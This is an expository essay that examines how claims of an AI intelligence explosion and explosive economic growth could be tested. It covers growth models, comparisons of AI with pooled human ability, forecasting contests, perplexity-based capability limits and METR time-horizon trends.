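# Tests for an intelligence explosion and for explosive economic growth from AI

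## What the two claims say and what a test of them needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up dramatically as a result. In the strong version, software keeps improving itself until it can achieve more in mental work than all humans together. Explosive economic growth is a separate forecast that, once firms widely use advanced AI in production, economic output will keep growing by 20% or 30% a year. Rich countries now grow by roughly 2% a year. Writers have used "singularity" for either idea, and sometimes for both.

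Academics mostly ignored these forecasts for decades. That has changed, partly because AI companies now leave most of their programming to their own models, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They judge that automation has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger one, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

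### Either claim could be true without the other

AI could improve very fast without raising economic output much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this case by dividing AI's abilities into two kinds. Narrow abilities help to find better algorithms, and broad abilities help to produce everything else. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. So systems might improve rapidly at work that a computer can check quickly, such as optimizing code or proving theorems, and much more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that beats humans in every area might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and regulators may have to give approval.

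The reverse case, explosive growth without an intelligence explosion, is older. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) cites a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which firms scan human brains and run the copies as software. Skilled labour then becomes as easy to multiply as computers, and the world economy doubles within months, although no mind in the model is smarter than an existing human or invents one that is. In the economist William Nordhaus's model in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), computers improve at a steady rate and no machine designs its successor, but growth still rises without limit if computers can replace labour easily enough.

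Some people accept one claim and reject the other. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the intelligence claim is plainly false, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he sets the economic claims aside as weaker ones that deserve serious consideration. Economic growth and AI progress interact, since a richer economy can buy more chips and more chips make better AI. But a rise in benchmark scores is weak evidence about GDP, and flat GDP is weak evidence about what is happening inside an AI laboratory.

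### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good combined the two claims from the start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that this would lead to an "explosion" in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work.

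The widely quoted version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual, so a machine could meet it and still fall short of what humanity achieves collectively.

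Good's definition implies only that the machine can design one better machine. An explosion needs a long run of them, and the run continues only if each machine can find the next improvement about as easily as its predecessor found the last. Good gave no reason to expect that. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this unstated assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail, since improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. If a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines improve forever but their total gain never exceeds about 21%.

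Chalmers does not think this defeats the argument, because the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and for enough generations (he suggests a hundred as an illustration) to get far beyond the human level. That seems right, and it means Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on how fast the returns fall and over what range.

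Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, as Chalmers notes. That forecast failed, but its failure did not test his inference that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, because no such machine had been built.

Nordhaus devised a test for the economic claim, which Good had not done for his own claim. Nordhaus argued that the falling cost of computation has "no necessary implication" for the growth of the whole economy, which also runs on labour, energy and materials. Enthusiasts had long cited that fall, which averaged 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. He instead built a growth model in which an explosion can happen and derived what it implies for figures that statistical offices already publish, such as productivity growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. He set the threshold for an explosion, or singularity, at growth of 20% a year,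 and wanted the exercise to serve as a "running scoreboard" that anyone could update. He concluded from the published figures, which in his data end around 2015, that the singularity was not near.

### Growth rates, elasticities and the Jones model

A growth rate is a percentage change per period, which implies a doubling time. A quantity doubles in 35 years at 2% a year, in just under four years at 20%, and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Over twenty years, an economy grows to about 1.5 times its original size at 2% a year and to about 38 times at 20%.

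Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, as when a quantity goes from 100 to 120 to 144. Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In most models of an intelligence explosion, the growth rate itself therefore keeps rising.

Faster-than-exponential growth comes in two kinds, which people often confuse. One kind reaches infinity at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. Chalmers quotes an early example of Yudkowsky's in which AI systems design their own processors, and their speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The other kind has no such date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next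 and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued forever, the measure would eventually exceed any exponential but still be finite on any given day. Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that there will be a finite-time singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and a model that predicts this must break down at some earlier point.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. A quantity that goes 10, 100, 1,000 is growing exponentially, while its logarithm goes 1, 2, 3. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly. Because the rating scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The choice of scale is a bigger problem for intelligence, which has no settled unit, than for economic output, which has a fairly settled one despite room for dispute over price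 adjustments.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more fertilizer gives 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to state when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing hardware. They apply the idea to algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a 1% increase in efficiency raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, counting every way better AI helps AI research, the growth rate of efficiency rises. If the pace increases by less than 1%, the growth rate falls, and if it increases by exactly 1%, growth is exponential.

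A production function is the rule that links inputs to output, for an economy or for a laboratory. Much of the economic argument depends on the function's elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose an economy uses labour and computers, weighted equally in a standard textbook function, and computers become a thousand times more abundant while labour stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and even a millionfold increase in computers would not take it past double, because scarce labour limits output. Output rises about 32-fold with an elasticity of 1 and about 266-fold with an elasticity of 2.

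Economists also need to distinguish between growth that comes from using more inputs and growth that comes from using them better. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the capital stock by 3%. Suppose also that workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital receive 40%. Weighted by those shares, the inputs account for 1.8 percentage points of growth. The remaining 1.2 points are growth in total factor productivity. Because this is a residual, it includes any errors in measuring the other quantities as well as improvements in technology.

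Finally, most current work on AI progress borrows a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Ord writes the flow of new ideas in this model as δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant for the researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find, as economists have observed in fields from farming to computer chips. With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps improving but its growth rate declines, so steady growth requires an ever larger research workforce.

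If AI does the research, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much harder new ideas have become to find. Suppose that after each doubling a laboratory needs 1.5 times the research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. It has twice the effort, so the next doubling comes sooner. If it needs three times the effort, progress slows. The break-even point is exactly two. Researchers try to estimate the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort needed to sustain it. The return is about 1.7 in the first case, 0.6 in the second and 1 at break-even.

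This arithmetic assumes that AI does all of the research and that a bigger workforce needs no extra computing power for its experiments. Both are doubtful. Ord adds that the model only describes an increase in the amount of labour, so it may understate what AI could do if it also became more intelligent.

### What makes a test operational

Authors often use the same words for different events. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses the term for a milder outcome, exponential growth in capabilities as AI develops better AI. If AI-built AI doubled in capability every year for ten years, that would arguably meet the interview study's definition but would certainly not meet Cunningham's. Whether it met the definition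 that Chan and colleagues use would depend on how fast progress had been before.

A test needs a named quantity with a stated scale, and a source of data that people can consult. Such data can be hard to find: Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much AI laboratories spend on running models to do research.

A test also needs a threshold, which the tester has to set before looking at the data. Because there are several scales to choose from, anyone who sets the threshold afterwards can get the result they want. The measure must also stay above the threshold for a stated period, because a short burst is weak evidence. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to world population and found that it would reach infinity in 2026. Thorstad cites the case as a warning, because the curve fitted past data well but population growth then slowed.

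Finally, a test needs a possible result that would count against the claim. Yudkowsky, who defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, proposed in 2013 that each side write down its assumed returns on investment in intelligence, so that the historical record could be used to rule some of them out. The version of the claim in which a quantity reaches infinity is the hardest to test, because no finite record can show that it will. Ord argues that, outside the simplest model, returns observed over a limited period cannot settle whether it will.

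Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a test that a claim can fail. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They roughly estimate that acceleration in AI progress becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The data they found suggest about 9%, which is below that threshold, but this is an average over roughly the period since early 2025, and they think the figure has been rising. The 9% is based on Anthropic engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too high.

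A test of conditions shows whether the ingredients of an acceleration are in place. It can give warning, but its reliability depends on the model behind it. A test of occurrence looks for the event itself, such as output growth above 20% a year or a year's worth of AI progress within a month. It depends less on theory but gives a result late. Chan and colleagues distinguish the two in their list of what AI companies should report to governments. Estimates of the return to research would help to judge how likely an explosion is, while the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency gains would help to detect its start.

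Tests of expectations use what people believe will happen. In 2025 the AI evaluator METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median answer was a 20% chance among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. Market prices also reflect what investors and lenders believe about growth. Such figures are quick to collect and concern the future, but they mainly show what forecasters believe, and are evidence about AI only to the extent that the forecasters know something about it.

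## Comparing software with the pooled cognitive ability of humans

Testing the strong version of an intelligence explosion requires a numerical estimate of what all humans together can do. Most published comparisons are between AI and individuals, which avoids the problem.

### From the best individual to everyone combined

Definitions of superhuman software differ in how much human ability the software must surpass. Good's ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever. Nordhaus quotes a later definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which requires a superintelligence to be "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, from science to dealing with people. On the usual reading of Good, Bostrom's definition is stricter, because the machine has to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best negotiator at negotiation, not just the cleverest single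 person. Read literally, Good's phrase "any man" includes the chemist and the negotiator too, so the two definitions nearly coincide. The strictest definition requires software to surpass the combined ability of all humans.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of the research group Forethought, adopts a much less demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, which only requires a system to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

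A system can pass one of these thresholds and fail the next. Software that outdid the greatest living mathematician at everything she does, including her mediocre French and amateur chess, would pass Good's threshold on the usual reading. It would fail Bostrom's because it would still lose to a professional translator or a grandmaster. Software that beat every expert at their own subject could still fall far short of the combined output of human researchers if its owner had only enough chips to run one copy. The world has roughly ten million working researchers, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. If one copy were a thousand times as productive as an ordinary researcher, it would add 0.01% to their work, and the owner would need ten thousand copies to match them.

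AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that these in some ways match work that would have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. AlphaFold is arguably ahead of the whole human pool on that one task, but it can do almost nothing else. Anyone claiming that software exceeds humanity therefore has to specify the range of work as well as the amount.

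Anyone making the comparison also has to specify which humans are included and whether they may use AI. The 8 billion people alive outnumber working researchers 800 to one, and people with chatbots and coding tools can do more than the same people without them. If the humans may use any software, software alone can at best equal them, and only when people no longer add anything. Nordhaus describes his singularity in roughly these terms, as the point where humans make no difference to economic performance.

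### Operations per second

The crudest way to measure the pool is to compare the hardware of computers and human brains. Nordhaus puts the capacity of a human brain at up to about 10^18 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 ran at 93 × 10^15, and top speeds had been growing by 82% a year. He concluded that supercomputers would reach the brain's level by 2017. His own figures imply a date of about 2020, because the machines needed to become almost eleven times faster, which takes four years at that growth rate.

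If each brain performs 10^18 operations per second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^27. If the fastest single machine kept growing at 82% a year, it would match all eight billion brains 38 years after matching one. All the world's chips combined would reach that level sooner.

None of this shows what the machines can do. Nordhaus warns that speed does not easily translate into intelligence and only gives scientists raw material to work with. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that, by some measures, language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. At Nordhaus's growth rate, an error by that factor would shift the date of parity by 19 years. The gap will also change as algorithms improve, even without more chips.

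### Counting AI systems as researchers

A more informative method treats AI systems as workers and multiplies the number of copies by the speed and work quality of each. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this method to research, informally defining AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to match the contribution of all the AI systems in use.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of what they call the AI population, starting from the price of running models. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). By early 2025, a faster and better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop, or around tenfold a year. With a fixed stock of chips, a company could therefore run about ten times as many copies of equal ability each year. The stock of chips for running models was also growing, by very roughly 2.5 times a year.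 Together, these rates give 25-fold growth a year in the AI population. Improvements that developers make after the main training, such as better prompting and the use of tools, might triple that to 75-fold, though the tripling is an informal estimate by Anthropic. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

The tenfold figure has some independent support. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which multiply to about 13.5-fold a year. But in a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for the growth of training compute in 2022–2024.

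They also state that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, based on annual increases of 2,400% and 4%. At these rates, AI cognitive labour doubles about every two and a half months and human cognitive labour about every 18 years. Comparing doubling times therefore gives a smaller but still very large ratio of roughly 80.

Suppose that AI research effort starts at a thousandth of human research effort and grows 25-fold a year. It would reach 2.5% of the human total after one year, 62.5% after two, and parity after ln 1,000 ÷ ln 25, or about 2.1 years. Growth in the human workforce would delay parity by about ten days. A year after parity, AI would supply about 25 times as much research effort as people do.

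If AI effort grows 25-fold a year, starting at a millionth of the human total instead of a thousandth only doubles the time to parity, from 2.1 years to 4.3. Parity also takes 4.3 years if AI effort starts at a thousandth but grows only fivefold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch a case that starts with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. At 25-fold a year, that population would pass the ten million human researchers after 1.4 years and the number of people alive about two years later.

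They don't assume that present rates will last. They think training runs can grow perhaps another 10,000-fold before electricity supply and other limits stop them. For the decade after parity, they give a conservative scenario in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year and an aggressive one in which it grows 25-fold a year. Their table puts the total increase in the conservative scenario at ten-million-fold, which is what fivefold a year implies, but a later passage mistakenly puts it at ten-billion-fold. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that AI would probably deliver a century of technological progress within a decade, because they think a 10,000-fold increase would be enough, even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

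### When adding up researchers fails

Adding up cognitive ability across researchers is only meaningful if enough weak researchers are worth one strong one. Sometimes they are. If a thousand researchers work independently and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. But if the problem is beyond all of them, the chance is zero however many there are. Copies of one model are also less independent than people, because if the model always fails at a particular step, every copy will fail there.

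The price data illustrate the difficulty. They track the cost of a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and show that systems as good as GPT-3.5 became much cheaper, but no number of copies of GPT-3.5 could run a research programme. The 25-fold rate makes most sense once individual systems can do a researcher's whole job. MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly use it to project what happens from then on, though they also quote it as the current rate. They do not measure AI's present share of research effort, and the thousandth in the example above is an invented figure.

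Even able researchers get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this with an exponent like λ in Jones's model. If λ were 0.5, having 25 times as many researchers would produce only five times as much research.

The count may also be too low, because a company can use an efficiency gain to run smarter systems instead of more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. A modest gain in quality might therefore be worth far more than doubling the number of copies. That seems right, but it makes the count harder to interpret, because no fixed number of extra copies is equivalent to a given gain in quality. If no number of ordinary researchers could make a particular discovery, a count of researchers can't measure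 the ability to make it.

### The share of tasks that software does better

Another method, which needs no exchange rate, is to list tasks and count those on which software beats people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite several results of this kind. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts with doctoral training. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, AI systems matched human specialists when both had up to about four hours. The length of the tasks that AI could complete (its time horizon) was also rising fast.

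The result depends on which tasks the test's writers include. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such tests mostly contain self-contained problems with quick feedback, while working researchers also have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for an experiment to finish. The missing tasks can matter even if there are few of them. A system that does 95% of research tasks better than anyone may speed up research enormously or hardly at all, depending on whether the other 5% delay the rest.

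The opponents in these tests are also nearly always individuals. Software that beat the best specialist on every task on a complete list would meet Bostrom's definition, but it might still lose to a hundred specialists who divided up a problem and checked each other's work.

### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Contests between a human team and an AI team are rare, but they come closer to comparing pooled human ability with pooled AI ability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run one over several seasons, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots answer the same questions. The professionals won the summer 2026 season by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce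 a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots caught up between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change from spring to summer is too small to count as progress. The summer result is compatible with a modest lead for one team, so it does not prove that the teams are equal.

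In the same season and on the same platform, the best individual humans were still ahead of the best software, although the human team was not clearly ahead of the software team. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

Wilson also reports that when Metaculus expanded the AI team to all 274 bots, it scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. If forecasting ability simply added up across bots, the larger team would have done better. A better method of combining forecasts might give the weak bots less weight, but it would first have to identify them. The same must hold for people, which is a reason to doubt that the ability of "all humans combined" is a simple total.

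Ten people are not all of humanity, and forecasting uses only a small part of what people can do together. The forecasters don't have to build anything, train successors, or spend decades extending each other's results. Some of the ten bots may also run on the same underlying models, which would give the AI team fewer than ten independent forecasts.

Other forecasting comparisons have weaker opponents or a different design. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched elite human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving software was being compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells elite forecasters' predictions,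 but the objection is sound. The Metaculus Cup has live human opponents, but they compete as individuals. De Neufville (2026), who was working with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August 2026. AI systems took the top two places when the cup ended in September.

Prediction markets pool the judgment of more people, because a market price combines the bets of many traders. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some of its questions, and Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, checked in *The Copier Line* whether any of them improved on it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the market price, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest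 to doing so were an AI system called Cassi and the median of the human superforecasters. Some of the traders may themselves be bots, so the market price may not reflect only human judgment.

### Why exhausted benchmarks cannot show the distance

Once software outperforms humans, most benchmarks can't measure by how much, because they have a maximum score. A system slightly better than the people who wrote the questions and a system a thousand times better will both score close to 100%, and any difference between their scores may be luck.

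The answer key also limits how much ability a test can measure. For GPQA, 61 experts wrote the questions, and agreement with other experts determined which answers were correct. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, more than 74% of the questions have uncontroversial answers. On the rest, a system that understood the science better than the experts might lose marks for correct answers. There is also no pooled human score for comparison, because humanity as a whole has never taken the test.

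Test-writers can respond with harder questions, but someone must be able to grade the answers. Harder questions work well where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, and less well for a research strategy or a political judgement. Open-ended tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no maximum score, but writing a program that runs ten times faster does not mean the programmer is ten times more able.

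### Perplexity as a measure of distance

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that has no ceiling at the human level. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, and only the unpredictability of the text itself limits how low it can go. Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that a model acquires by learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

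OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to resolve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a decline in loss of 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards.

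Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested perplexity as the measure.

The scale has no reference point for humans, which this comparison needs. OpenAI could ask its engineers to guess the next token in a file of code, but their scores would be a poor measure of how well they write software, let alone of what humanity can do. Researchers have to learn how loss relates to ability by observing what models can do at each level of loss, and the relationship is hard to predict. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted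 which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The Rupture Brief reports that in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. That difference arose entirely after pretraining. Kaplan expects that if companies capped only loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more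 dangerous route.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code, so their numbers are on different scales. Mowshowitz adds that the score depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz still considers the measure useful for following one company's models over time, but even then it can miss large gains in capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have nearly the same loss, though GPT-5.2 is far more capable.

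In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much perplexity misses in general, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of these models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A company that held perplexity constant could therefore keep moving away from the human level at around half the usual speed. Ivanov is not sure the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap gave their developers a new reason to improve everything except pretraining.

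## Telling an explosion from fast but steady progress

Benchmark scores, contest results and losses each measure the level of capability at a given date. Whether progress counts as an explosion depends on how that level changes over time. Some definitions require only a large jump in the speed of progress, which may then hold steady at the new pace, while the strictest require a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date.

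### Three kinds of growth

If a measure of capability always takes 12 months to double, it grows exponentially. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The first four take 22.5 months, and all the remaining doublings together take another 1.5. The measure therefore grows without limit as month 24 approaches, which is called a finite-time singularity.

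Now suppose the doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n. These times also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The third and fourth doublings together take 7 months, the next four take 7.6 and the next eight take about 8. The measure eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date.

| Doublings completed | Steady 12 months | 12/n months | Halving each time |
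|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 12 | month 12 | month 12 |
| 2 | month 24 | month 18 | month 18 |
| 3 | month 36 | month 22 | month 21 |
| 4 | month 48 | month 25 | month 22.5 |
| 100 | month 1,200 | month 62 | just before month 24 |

The two accelerating curves are identical for the first 18 months and differ by one month at the third doubling, which is well within the error of any measurement of AI. The curve with the singularity then reaches it before the other curve completes a fourth doubling. A short series can therefore show that growth is speeding up, but can hardly show whether it is heading for a singularity.

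### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion work in continuous time. They set the rate of improvement equal to k × A^r, where A is the level of capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the 24-month curve. Any r above 1 eventually leads to a singularity. If r is 1.1, the first four doublings take 12, 11.2, 10.4 and 9.7 months, which looks like nearly steady progress, and the singularity is 15 years away.

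The 12/n curve doesn't fit this equation. The curve requires a rate of improvement roughly proportional to A × log A, which could arise, for example, if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed slightly more as their numbers grew. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord argues that this is a peculiarity of the equation and that we should expect the middle kind of growth.

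Ord's argument starts from the fact that AI improves in rounds. Developers must design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes six months, only finitely many rounds have finished by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so capability is still finite, however fast the gains grow. Improvement proportional to A² gives a singularity in continuous time, but only doubly exponential growth in rounds of fixed length. Capability also stays finite if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even a minute.

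A singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of a month fail it, because their sum has no limit, while rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it. The only other requirement is that capability grows without bound, which is much easier to satisfy because adding one unit per round is enough.

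Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when both conditions hold, and that exceeding one does not make up for failing the other. For example, if the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A, growth is extremely fast but there is no singularity. A singularity does occur if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, even though each round adds just 1/n to A.

Doubling times can therefore mislead. If a company releases one model a year, and successive models improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling times in those four years are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the same as in the curve that ends at month 24. But four years have passed, and the process can continue forever, because each year contains more doublings than the last. An analyst who recorded one doubling time per model would wrongly predict a singularity.

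The continuous models leave this out because they let every tiny gain feed back at once, so that gains compound infinitely often in any interval. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real rounds could become arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. In seconds, an AI system can redesign the software that connects it to its tools, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Ord considers it plausible that growth would start out exponential at human speed, accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off.

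Ord largely makes the best reply himself. A model can be useful even if it breaks down before the infinity it predicts. If capability levels off only after rising by many orders of magnitude, an accelerating curve might describe most of the rise better than an exponential. Continuous equations also work well when the steps are short. Ord's example is feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, which rises in steps that people often can't hear.

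The strength of this reply depends on how sharp the acceleration is. If a round takes a month, the continuous equation becomes unreliable once capability doubles in about a month. Starting from a doubling time of 12 months, that happens after a 12-fold rise in capability if the acceleration is sharp (r = 2), but only after a 60-billion-fold rise if it is gentle (r = 1.1).

Ord also warns against taking comfort from his result. If automation made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

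### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known series to which people apply these distinctions. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

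*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later revised the task set, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the trends on the two sets.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
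|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for models before 2023) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

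Later starting dates give shorter doubling times on both sets of tasks, which suggests that progress has sped up. But for models since 2023, the doubling time also fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, when METR changed the tasks. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper for the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Part of any acceleration seen by comparing the two figures therefore comes from the change of tasks.

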